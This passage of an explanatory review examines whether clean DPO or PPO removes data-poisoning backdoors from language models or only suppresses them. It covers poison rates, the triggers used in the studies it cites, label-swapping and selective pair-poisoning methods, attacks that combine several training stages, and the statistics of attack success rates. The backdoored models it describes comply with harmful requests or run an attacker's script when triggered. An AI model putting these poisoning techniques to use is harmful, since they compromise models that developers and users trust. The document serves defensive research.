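# Does safety fine-tuning remove backdoors from language models or only suppress them?

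## Backdoors, training stages and what it means to remove one

A backdoor in a language model is a learned link between a trigger in the input and a behaviour that the model does not otherwise show. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a situation. An attacker usually plants the backdoor by altering some of the model's training data (data poisoning). Security researchers also call backdoors "trojans".

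Language models are trained in several stages, and the last of these usually teach the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. A backdoor from an earlier stage often stops working afterwards, but it may be either gone or inactive and easy to reactivate. Researchers have long regarded fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) as a natural defence against backdoors, but *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed. In work from 2018, fine-tuning and pruning (deleting some of a network's units) could each fail against a sophisticated attack when used alone, but combining them weakened or removed some attacks. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) still consider it an unsolved problem to remove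 a backdoor completely without harming the model's ordinary performance.

### Training stages and who supplies the data

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a model's training from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 family, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data and the intermediate versions for every stage.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens at this stage. The pretraining mix is 76.1% crawled web pages and 13.6% academic PDFs, and the rest is code, mathematics and encyclopaedias. Next comes midtraining on 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. More than half of the midtraining data comes from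 sources that the developers label synthetic, including worked reasoning produced by other organisations' models. Training on long documents then completes the base model, which can continue a text but is not yet an assistant.

Post-training turns it into one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to instructions. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. One common method trains a separate reward model to score responses in line with these labels, then uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, to raise the language model's score. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods penalise the model for moving away from the version it started from, called the reference model. Olmo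 3's reasoning models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which many of the answers can be checked automatically.

Base training of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, while post-training took about nine days, including repeated trial runs. Safety training is therefore much shorter than the pretraining whose effects it may have to undo.

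Each stage also has its own suppliers, which gives attackers a different way in. Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, which anyone can write to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker can also buy expired domains. Large datasets often consist of links to many separate web domains, and whoever buys one that has expired can serve altered content to every developer who still downloads from it.

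SFT examples come from paid annotators, outside contractors and other models. An attacker could infiltrate a contractor, though Souly and colleagues note that how practical this would be is less well studied. The simplest attack on preference data is to swap the labels so that the harmful response is marked as preferred whenever the trigger appears in the prompt. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, point out that third parties often supply both kinds of data and that developers cannot always verify them. They consider training less exposed when a fixed rule scores the answers, because there are no outside preference labels to swap. Someone with direct access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can edit them without poisoning any data.

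### A harmless backdoor and how to measure it

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a recipe assistant using SFT on 10,000 questions with polite answers. An attacker alters 100 of these examples by adding the code word "cobalt" to the question and replacing the answer with an insult. SFT pushes the model to match all 10,000 answers, and the code word is the one feature that reliably separates the rude ones from the polite ones. The trained model therefore answers "seven minutes" when a user asks how long to boil an egg, but calls the user an idiot if the question ends with "cobalt". "Cobalt" is the trigger, and the backdoor is the learned link from that word to the insults.

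The poison rate is the fraction of a stated dataset that the attacker has altered, here 1% of the SFT set. The same poisoned examples can be a large or tiny fraction depending on which dataset they are measured against. Sanderson and colleagues trained on 24,500 SFT examples, 4,500 of which showed the model refusing a harmful request. They report a poison rate of 2% of the refusals, which is 90 examples, or under 0.4% of the full SFT set.

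A poisoning rate can mislead even when it is correct, because a backdoor's success can depend far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest one's. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, but that is still about 6,000 times as many tokens as the poison in these experiments.

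To find out whether a backdoor works, researchers put the trigger into a set of test prompts and count. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour}}{\text{all triggered test prompts}}$$

Suppose the company asks its assistant 200 cooking questions with "cobalt" added and gets 190 insults, an ASR of 95%. It then asks the same 200 questions without the code word and gets one insult, a clean ASR of 0.5%. The second figure is needed because an assistant that insulted everybody would have an ASR of 100% but no backdoor. Souly and colleagues also test near-triggers, strings similar to the real one (such as "cobolt"), to see how precisely the model has learned the link. Both rates also depend on which prompts the tester chooses and on who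 or what judges the answers.

A well-made backdoor has a high ASR and a clean ASR close to zero. Sanderson and colleagues achieved this with their 90 poisoned examples. The models complied with more than 90% of harmful requests with the trigger and almost none without it.

### Three things that "removed" can mean

The company now gives its assistant preference training on clean data, in which polite answers always beat rude ones. It repeats the test with "cobalt" and finds no insults in 200 answers. It might then announce that safety training has removed the backdoor, but that claim could mean any of three things.

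The weakest claim of removal is that the behaviour no longer appears in a test. An attack success rate (ASR) of zero supports this directly for the prompts and trigger the company tried. Sanderson and colleagues report an ASR near zero for their jailbreak backdoor after clean DPO and after clean PPO, but they call the backdoor "deactivated" because later poisoning could bring it back.

A stronger claim is that no practical change brings the behaviour back, such as rewording the prompt, fine-tuning the model for a new job, or training it on a little more poison. "Practical" has to exclude heavy retraining on poison, because enough examples of insults after "cobalt" will teach the behaviour to any model, even a clean one. The test is whether the behaviour returns more easily than a clean model would learn it.

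The strictest claim of removal is that nobody could tell the cleaned model from one that was never poisoned. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this as a cleaning procedure producing a model "essentially the same" as one drawn from a population of clean models whose makers had no contact with the suspect one. In the stronger version, the procedure must produce any particular model with nearly the same probability as a draw from that population would. A looser version, for models that predict numbers, requires only that the two models' predictions differ by no more than a small fixed amount on every input.

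Testing alone cannot establish that a backdoor has been removed. Goldwasser and other co-authors showed in 2022 that an attacker can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that no feasible test detects unless the tester can also break standard encryption. Any guarantee has to come from how the cleaning method works, and the 2024 paper provides one using a technique from the 1980s. For example, suppose a program adds numbers in clock arithmetic but gives wrong answers on a scattered 15% of inputs. To add two numbers safely, a user can add a random amount to one, subtract the same amount from the other, and have the program sum the results. The user then repeats this with fresh random amounts and keeps the most common answer. The faults no longer affect the result, even though nobody has located them. The proofs cover problems whose right answers lie close to linear functions, polynomials or certain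 simple yes-or-no functions. They do not cover language models, for which the strictest sense of removal remains an ideal.

The recipe assistant can meet the weakest standard and miss the other two. Suppose preference training has made insults rarer in general without undoing the effect of the code word. The chance of an insult is now one in 5,000 when the question contains "cobalt" and one in a million when it doesn't. Two hundred test questions will almost certainly turn up nothing, but comparing the model's probabilities with a clean model's will distinguish the two, because "cobalt" still has an unusual effect. A practical change then brings the backdoor back. A customer fine-tunes the assistant on blunt restaurant reviews, none of which contains the code word. This makes the assistant less polite, and the insults return, but only after "cobalt". A clean assistant given the same fine-tuning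 becomes curt but treats "cobalt" like any other word.

A model that fails the strictest standard, full indistinguishability, does not necessarily still have a backdoor. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) finds that a model which has "unlearned" part of its data can remain distinguishable from one retrained without that data, even when all the data was clean. Some traces therefore come from the cleaning rather than from an attack, so a usable standard for language models has to be slightly less strict. A backdoor counts as removed when the model behaves, and responds to further training, like a model that was never trained on the poisoned data. It counts as suppressed when it no longer appears in tests but is easier to bring back than it would be to create in a model never trained on that data. Reactivation is the return of a dormant backdoor after a change to the model or its inputs.

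### The never-poisoned control

Both definitions depend on a second model, the never-poisoned control, which is trained the same way but without the poison. For the recipe assistant, the control would start from the same base model, train on the same 10,000 SFT examples with the 100 original answers restored, and then go through the same preference training with the same settings.

The idea comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to erase the influence of chosen training data from a finished model. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) takes as its ideal a model that behaves as if the poison had never been in the data. The sure way to get one is to retrain from scratch without the poison. The paper also explains that a model's performance on the erased examples proves little unless it is compared with a retrained model's.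 An image classifier retrained without any pictures of cats should fail on cats, but one retrained without a random handful of ordinary pictures should do about as well on them as before. The paper tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, and none undid every kind of attack, even though each was given all of the poisoned examples to erase.

Tests for backdoors also need a control. Say an auditor trains the cleaned recipe assistant on ten fresh "cobalt" insults, and its ASR jumps to 60%. If the control also jumps to 60% after the same ten examples, the auditor has shown only that the habit is easy to learn, but if the control reaches only 5%, part of the old backdoor survived. Clean models also have weaknesses. Reese and colleagues found that models can pick up exploitable shortcuts from unpoisoned data, and that ordinary errors repeatedly caused false alarms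 in their programme's detectors.

A model retrained from scratch without the identified poison may still contain the backdoor if the defender missed some of the poisoned examples, which would make the model an unreliable control. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), this kind of retraining still performed poorly when the defender had found 80% of the poisoned examples or fewer, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

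Two clean training runs with different random seeds produce different models, so a single control can mislead. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore use a population of clean models for comparison. Each control for SFT poison requires repeating SFT and preference training, while each control for pretraining poison requires repeating nearly all of training. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of one full run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at $2.75 million.

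### Building on a model that others trained

Many organisations fine-tune a model they have downloaded or bought access to, and know little or nothing about the data it was trained on. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the risk with a tax authority that commissions a model to screen returns for fraud. The supplier delivers a model that is 90% accurate on ordinary returns but approves any return containing a secret change in how the address is written. The authority's accuracy tests do not reveal this backdoor.

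Such a buyer is in a worse position than any of the researchers above. It does not know the trigger, so it cannot measure the ASR, and it does not have the original data, so it cannot train a control. It can add its own safety training and hope that this deals with any backdoor. That would protect the buyer with little extra work if clean training removes backdoors. But if clean training only suppresses them, the model will pass the buyer's checks, and later fine-tuning, perhaps by the buyer's own customers, could bring the behaviour back.

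It is hard to say how urgent this is in practice. As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues had seen no hidden triggers used outside research, although they had seen cruder attacks, such as files on model-sharing sites that ran malicious code. They also warn that cleaning a model lowers its ordinary accuracy somewhat, whether or not it had a backdoor.

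## A jailbreak backdoor followed by clean DPO or PPO

A jailbreak backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse when the request contains the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues (June 2026) give good evidence that clean DPO and clean PPO stop such a backdoor from working. Their evidence that it is "merely deactivated" comes from other runs, in which they also poisoned the preference data. Those runs could have looked the same even if clean preference training removed the backdoor entirely.

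### Setting up the backdoor

Sanderson and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. To poison a refusal in the SFT data, they added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to the harmful request and replaced the refusal with a compliant answer. They measured SFT poison rates as percentages of the refusals, so 0.5% is about 22 examples and 4% is 180.

For preference training, Sanderson and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people compared two answers and marked the more helpful or more harmless one. They poisoned the data by adding the trigger sentence to some prompts and swapping their labels. PPO then reused the poisoned prompts, so the trigger appeared again while the corrupted reward model scored the language model's answers.

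A poisoned SFT example gives the model an explicit harmful answer to copy, while a swapped pair only relabels two answers already in the dataset, and sometimes neither is harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to ambush Joe Biden. One answer claims not to know and the other says that this is a serious question, so swapping the labels teaches the model almost nothing about compliance.

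The researchers tested each model with and without the trigger on 250 harmful requests held out of the SFT data. They counted an attack as successful if the model complied, and as failed if it refused or its answer made no sense. This measure is crude because it counts "I'm here to help with that request", which contains no help, the same as a page of detailed instructions. They therefore also scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean preferences, which tends to give lower scores to answers with more harmful detail. If the scores have the same distribution with and without the trigger, the trigger is not making the answers noticeably more harmful.

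### After clean preference training

As far as the test could show, clean DPO completely undid a backdoor that had worked on over 90% of triggered requests. On Qwen3 1.7B, the ASR was 0% at every SFT poison rate up to 4%, and the two score distributions overlapped. PPO with a clean reward model also brought the ASR close to zero, and on Llama-3 8B the scores were no longer separated.

The overlapping scores provide evidence beyond the zero ASR, because a model that became evasive or only partly complied after the trigger could pass the ASR test and still score lower. With 250 prompts, neither measure can rule out that the trigger still works at a low rate.

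SFT had taught the models to comply with requests containing the trigger sentence, and the clean preference data used in DPO and PPO did not pair that sentence with refusals. General training towards harmless answers still carried over to triggered requests. It may have erased the link between the sentence and compliance, or it may have made refusal strong enough to outweigh a link that was still there.

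### Poisoned preference data on its own

To tell these apart, Sanderson and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker also controls the preference data. Others had measured how much such an attacker can do.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a dishonest annotator who writes harmful prompts ending in "SUDO" and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. They simulated this on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The reward model was easy to corrupt. An unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safe answer in about 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or 212 conversations, lowered this to 42.5% when the trigger was present and did not reduce accuracy without it. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), which describes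 an attack that makes models mention a chosen entity favourably or unfavourably, likewise found that poisoning did not affect reward models' performance on clean preference data.

Passing the backdoor from the reward model to the language model took about ten times as much poisoned data. At both model sizes, it appeared in the language model only when Rando and Tramèr altered about 5% of the pairs. A second pass of PPO lowered this to 3%, but the resulting backdoor was weaker. They attribute this resistance partly to PPO's design, in which the attacker can choose the prompts but the reward model can score only the answers the language model writes.

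Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, ran the same kind of attack against DPO, using the same 42,537 preference pairs and three models of about 7 billion parameters. An attacker who picked pairs at random still needed to poison 4–5% of them, but one who selected the most useful pairs needed only 0.5%. To select them, the attacker trains a copy of the model on clean data, ranks the pairs by how strongly the copy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and swaps the labels of the top-ranked pairs. On Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the triggered answers 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness when 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned this way, and 3.43 when 4% were poisoned at random. The selective attack requires access to the whole dataset and to a similar model. The most useful pairs for Llama 2 hardly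 overlapped with those for the other two models.

A model can also learn the attacker's preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs with 10% poisoned pairs on two models. The models favoured the attacker's answer in 6.5% and 1.3% of cases before training, and in 98.7% and 99.6% afterwards. Yet the rise in attack success rate on new prompts was limited. The paper suggests this is because DPO trains a model to favour one answer over another, which does not necessarily make the model likely to write the favoured answer.

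### Poison in both stages

These studies focus on the preference stage. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for this type of attack, deliberately leaves SFT unchanged. Sanderson and colleagues argue that this misses a danger, because each stage could have its own attacker. They call it the "single-attacker illusion" when a developer tests each attack separately, finds that each seems negligible, and overlooks their possible combined effect.

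For DPO on Qwen3 1.7B, they report these results:

| SFT poison (share of refusals) | Preference poison (share of pairs) | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two attacks "additive" because a poisoning budget of 1.5% works better when split between the stages than when used on either alone. The split attack also reached a high ASR after fewer training steps than the attack on DPO alone. But the budget adds percentages of two very different datasets. If they used the same 42,537 preference pairs as the earlier studies, the attack on DPO alone altered about 638 pairs, whereas the split attack altered about 425 pairs and 22 SFT examples. The split attack would then have been more successful than the attack on DPO alone while altering fewer examples.

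The illusion is less convincing here than the name implies. The SFT attacker looks harmless in isolation, but the preference attacker succeeded alone on 232 of 250 requests, so any developer who tested for that attack would have noticed it.

Sanderson and colleagues call poisoning the SFT data and poisoning the reward model "complementary" attacks, because each needs the other. The term fits PPO better than DPO. On Llama-3 8B, poisoned SFT followed by a clean reward model had no visible effect, and neither did clean SFT followed by a poisoned reward model. When 5% of the reward model's data was poisoned, however, 0.5% SFT poison was enough to separate the triggered scores clearly from the rest, and more SFT poison widened the gap.

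A likely reason is that PPO can only reinforce answers the model already produces. Suppose training includes 1,000 triggered requests. A model that complies with one request in 10,000 will probably refuse all of them, so a reward model corrupted by the preference attacker will have no compliance to reward. A model with a working backdoor from the SFT attacker complies about 900 times, and the corrupted reward model gives each of those answers a high score, so PPO keeps the behaviour.

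The combined attack on PPO failed on Qwen3 1.7B even with 2% SFT poison and 10% reward-model poison. Sanderson and colleagues infer that a model needs a certain capacity for the two attacks to work together. One resistant model is weak evidence for a threshold, although it is compatible with Rando and Tramèr's finding that their 7- and 13-billion-parameter models were equally vulnerable. The caption above the paper's grid of PPO results contradicts the text by naming Qwen3 1.7B, so the successful runs in that grid probably used a larger model.

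Rando and Tramèr's results are harder to reconcile with the claim that poisoning the reward model alone achieves nothing. In their experiments, 5% poisoning was enough. Their main results come from an attack on both stages, because they put the same poison into their SFT data "out of simplicity", but they say in a footnote that the attack also works with clean SFT data. If so, some other difference, such as the models, the trigger or the training settings, must explain the disagreement with Sanderson and colleagues.

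### Maintaining a backdoor and reviving one

Sanderson and colleagues base their conclusion on these combined attacks. They write that the attack success rate "rises sharply from near zero" once an attacker poisons the preference data, and take this as confirmation that the SFT backdoor survived preference training.

The reported rise is a difference between separately trained models. All the models started preference training straight after SFT, when the backdoor was still fully active. The models that received clean preference training lost the backdoor, while those that received poisoned preference training kept it. None of the models in this comparison lost the backdoor and then regained it.

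The results fit erasure as well as they fit deactivation, so they don't show which one happened. If clean DPO and clean PPO erase the backdoor, SFT poisoning followed by clean preference training would give an ASR of zero, as it did. SFT poisoning followed by poisoned preference training would give a high ASR, because the swapped labels reward compliance after the trigger and so prevent erasure. Preference poisoning without SFT poisoning would give a lower ASR, because the model would have to learn the behaviour from scratch.

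If an attacker gets "cobalt" insults into both the recipe assistant's SFT data and its preference data, the finished assistant will insult people. That result doesn't show whether a second assistant, whose preference data was clean, still has a dormant backdoor. To find out, someone has to experiment on the second assistant.

Some of the paper's other wording fits this reading better than "deactivated" does. Sanderson and colleagues write that larger models "retain" the SFT poison through poisoned alignment, and elsewhere they refer to "DPO maintenance" of what the model learned in SFT. Both terms imply that the model had not yet lost what it had learned.

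The runs without SFT poison show what preference poison can do to a model with no earlier backdoor. In the PPO runs, the same corrupted reward model failed without SFT poison and succeeded with it, so the SFT backdoor must have contributed. In the DPO runs, 1% preference poison with a little SFT poison produced a higher ASR than 1.5% preference poison alone. Unless extra preference poison lowers the ASR, the SFT examples more than made up for the missing preference pairs. An active backdoor from SFT therefore makes a later attack easier when no clean stage comes between them. This is a risk for a developer with two compromised suppliers, whether or not clean training would have removed the backdoor.

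A direct test of deactivation would poison the cleaned model again, after clean DPO, and compare it with a never-poisoned control.

### A poisoned reward model after clean DPO

One experiment by Sanderson and colleagues comes close to this. They planted the backdoor in Llama-3 8B during SFT, gave the model clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a reward model trained on data that was 5% poisoned. The trigger had already stopped working when they introduced the poisoned reward model.

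The backdoor had not returned when the researchers scored the model's answers after 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500 steps of PPO. They concluded that clean DPO "acts as a filter", leaving a backdoor that the poisoned reward model could not reactivate. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 showed the same pattern.

The same level of reward-model poison had kept the backdoor working in Llama when PPO came directly after SFT, so the clean DPO stage must have removed something the attack depended on. Reward-model poison had also failed in Llama models with no SFT poison. In this respect, the cleaned model responded to further poisoning much like a model that had never been poisoned, as we would expect if clean DPO had removed the backdoor. The comparison is imperfect because the models without SFT poison had not gone through clean DPO.

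This is the paper's most relevant evidence on the question, and it counts against the view that the backdoor was "merely deactivated". But the test is weak, for the same reason that reward-model poison fails on its own. If clean DPO had cut compliance after the trigger to one request in 10,000, PPO would have had almost no compliant answers to reinforce, so a dormant backdoor could have remained in the weights undetected. Poisoned SFT examples or preference pairs would be a more sensitive test because they supply the harmful answers themselves.

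The PPO stage probably does not destroy every backdoor that reaches it. In Sanderson and colleagues' other three-stage runs, the backdoor was still clearly visible late in PPO when they poisoned the DPO data and the reward model, and it was also strong when they poisoned all three stages. PPO could therefore sustain a backdoor that was active when it began. Sanderson and colleagues did not show that PPO could revive a dormant one, so its failure to do so after clean DPO is hard to interpret.

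### Two attackers with different triggers

In another experiment, the SFT attacker and the preference attacker used different trigger phrases, so the preference data rewarded harmful answers only after the preference attacker's phrase and did not protect the SFT backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 1% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs, trained Llama-3 8B with DPO, and scored its answers to 100 requests for each combination of triggers.

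Without a trigger, the average score was 1.14. The DPO trigger lowered it to −5.23, so the answers were much more harmful. The SFT trigger lowered it to 0.44. With both triggers in the prompt, the scores closely matched those for the DPO trigger alone.

The drop of 0.70 points after the SFT trigger, about a ninth of the drop after the DPO trigger, is the paper's closest evidence of a remaining SFT backdoor. Part of that backdoor may have survived DPO, though too weakly to matter much in practice. Even a small remnant could make a backdoor easier to restore.

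The drop may instead have occurred because DPO had just taught the model to answer badly when a particular phrase appears in a harmful request, and the model generalised slightly to other phrases. A model with no SFT poison, given the same poisoned DPO and tested on the same SFT phrase, would show whether this accounts for the drop. The drop could also be due to chance. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, for example, the difference between two independent averages of 100 answers would have a standard error of about 0.42, so a gap of 0.70 would not be clearly distinguishable from noise.

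In the PPO version of the experiment, with 3% of the reward model's data poisoned, the SFT trigger produced no measurable shift and the PPO trigger barely produced one. A corrupted reward model helped preserve the SFT backdoor only when both attackers used the same phrase, which again suggests that the combined attacks work by maintaining the link between one specific phrase and the behavior it triggers.

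### Full training and adapters

The DPO and PPO runs also differ in which weights they changed. DPO updated all of the model's weights. PPO used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that freezes the existing weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, LoRA leaves $W$ alone and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

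$$W' = W + BA$$

In a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, full training can change about 16.8 million weights independently. A rank-128 adapter, the size Sanderson and colleagues used, has about 1 million trainable parameters.

The poisoned SFT weights therefore remain intact after clean PPO. Anyone who has the adapter as a separate file can detach it and recover the poisoned SFT model, which has an ASR above 90% at 2% SFT poison. In that narrow sense, PPO only deactivated the backdoor. But this follows from how LoRA stores its changes, and it would be true of any behaviour an adapter had trained away. Once a developer merges the adapter into the weights and distributes only the merged model, users can no longer recover the poisoned model by detaching the adapter.

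The difference also makes it hard to compare the two algorithms. Sanderson and colleagues describe DPO attacks as additive and PPO attacks as complementary, but their PPO runs used an adapter, a learning rate 16 times as high as in the DPO runs, and a penalty three times as large for moving away from the reference model. They followed published advice in raising the learning rate to make up for the adapter, but this only partly solves the problem. Any of these settings could have affected how well the backdoor survived.

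Other work gives some reason to think that adapters make it harder to teach a model a backdoor. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained small adapters of rank 8 and needed to poison 4–5% of the pairs, chosen at random. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also used adapters and had only limited success with 10% poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues changed all the weights and reached 92.8% success with 1.5%. The three studies used different models, triggers and measures of success, so the pattern is only suggestive. If adapters do have this effect, they may also make it harder to bring a backdoor back, and the failure of the poisoned reward model after clean DPO could be due partly to the adapter. Repeating that run with full-weight PPO would show whether it was.

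### How demanding the test was

Sanderson and colleagues tested clean preference training under fairly easy conditions. The attacker had altered at most 180 SFT examples, the model was trained on each of them once, and preference training followed immediately. Training on HH-RLHF also rewards harmless answers to harmful requests, which directly counters the behaviour that the backdoor produces. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, consider much of the research on data poisoning poorly matched to the threats that matter in practice. An attacker who knew what safety training was coming might well choose a behaviour that it does not cover.

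Clean DPO on the same kind of data can leave such a backdoor almost untouched. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during pretraining that made a command-line assistant download and run an attacker's script. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. The attack success rate (ASR) was 92.0% before clean DPO on HH-RLHF's safety preferences and 91.3% afterwards. Models pretrained without the poison never produced the command.

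## What a near-zero attack success rate leaves untested

An ASR of 91.3% after safety training clearly shows that a backdoor has survived, but zero is harder to interpret. The test may have been too small to catch a rare behaviour, the judge may have failed to recognise it, or the testers may not have known the trigger.

### Small samples and repeated attempts

After clean DPO, Sanderson and colleagues found that Qwen3 1.7B complied with none of 250 triggered requests. If the model really complied with a fraction $p$ of such requests, the chance of seeing no compliance in 250 independent trials would be $(1-p)^{250}$. The conventional 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

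$$(1-p)^{250} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/250} \approx 0.012$$

Such tests would therefore detect a true attack success rate above 1.2% at least 95% of the time, but they would miss a rate of 0.5% more than a quarter of the time.

Even 1.2% is tiny beside the 90% that such a backdoor can reach before DPO. But an attacker who can keep trying does not need a reliable backdoor. At 1.2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is:

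$$1 - (1 - 0.012)^{32} \approx 0.32$$

Hu and colleagues gave their command-line agent 32 attempts at each prompt, so their figures are not directly comparable to attack success rates from single attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that mismatches of this kind undermine many conclusions drawn from attack success rates.

The 32% figure also holds only if every request has the same chance of success. If three requests in 250 always succeed and the other 247 never do, the average is still 1.2%, but retrying gains the attacker nothing. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In this model, the share of requests that still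 fail after $N$ attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means that many requests almost never succeed. With an average of 1.2% and the second parameter, $\beta$, set to 1, about 5% of requests succeed within 32 attempts. For a given average, the success rate after repeated attempts is highest when all requests have equal chances, so 32% is the upper limit for an average of 1.2%.

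Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But their method needs some of the attempts to succeed. If every attempt fails, the best-fitting $\alpha$ is zero and the model predicts that all further attempts will fail, which adds nothing to the test result.

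A larger test would address this directly. About 3,000 failed attacks in a row would lower the 95% upper limit on the success rate to 0.1%. A tester would need about 9,500 to show that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds less than 1% of the time, again assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success.

### What the judge counts as a success

Sanderson and colleagues read the answers and counted nonsense as a failed attack. That is reasonable for measuring danger, since gibberish helps nobody, but it discards evidence about whether the backdoor was removed. If a cleaned model refuses politely without the trigger and produces gibberish with it, its ASR is zero even though the trigger still affects it. Counting a vague "yes" as a full success causes a different error. If safety training turned detailed harmful instructions into empty promises of help, the ASR would stay high even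 though most of the danger was gone.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, recommends publishing separate counts for refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish, mainly because automated judges can fail to detect compliance. Eight language models graded the same 900 answers to jailbreak prompts. The reference judge classed 128 answers as compliant. Llama-3.1-8B classed none as compliant, labelling 96 of those 128 as evasions and 32 as refusals. The two judges still agreed on 78.0% of the answers because most were obvious refusals. Many of the harmful answers were written as fiction or history, and the smaller judges apparently misclassified them as evasions because of that style.

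A researcher who relied on that judge would have reported an ASR of zero for a model that often complied. A count of 180 evasive answers and no compliant ones is a reason to read the evasive answers. Extra classes do not resolve every ambiguous answer. When the jailbreak prompts were encoded, the eight judges disagreed about garbled attempts to decode them, and counted between 49 and 100 of 100 answers as something other than a refusal.

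A failure to recognize compliance cannot explain Sanderson and colleagues' attack success rate of zero, because the same reading method found compliance in over 90% of cases before preference training. This before-and-after check is less reassuring with an automated judge, since safety training can change the style of an answer as well as its content. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes in style alone could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it missed, by up to 24 percentage points.

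Judges also mistake harmless answers for successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites research in which a large fraction of supposed jailbreaks contained invented or useless instructions. Repeated sampling magnifies these errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, then over 32 independent attempts per prompt it will report at least one success for about 28% of prompts, even when every answer is harmless.

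Scores from a clean reward model capture some of the detail that a yes-or-no judgement misses. In Sanderson and colleagues' combined attacks on PPO, heavier SFT poisoning made the triggered answers more harmful even where the attack success rate was similar.

Overlapping score distributions are good evidence against a general change in the answers, but only weak evidence against an occasional one, because a rare behaviour barely moves the average. In the experiment with two triggers, the active DPO trigger lowered the average score by 6.37 points. If a dormant backdoor produced answers that bad 1% of the time, the average would fall by only 0.06. With a standard deviation of 3 points and 250 answers in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.27, so the shift would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

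### Measuring the probability of the payload

A sampled answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. The model's probabilities also show how likely it was. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies the probability that a given prompt will produce a given behaviour, which can be well above zero even when every sampled answer looks safe.

For a backdoor, the natural quantity to measure is the probability of the payload, the output that the attacker wants. If the payload is a fixed text $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, its probability after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

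$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A tester can calculate this in one pass through the model, without generating any text.

In the earlier recipe assistant example, "cobalt" raised the chance of an insult from one in a million to one in 5,000. A few hundred sampled answers would probably miss this increase. If the insult is always the same sentence, this calculation immediately shows that "cobalt" makes it 200 times as likely.

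Every language model gives every sentence some small probability, so a figure above zero does not show that a backdoor remains. An odd word in the question may also shift the probabilities of a model that nobody poisoned. The tester should therefore calculate the effect of the trigger $t$,

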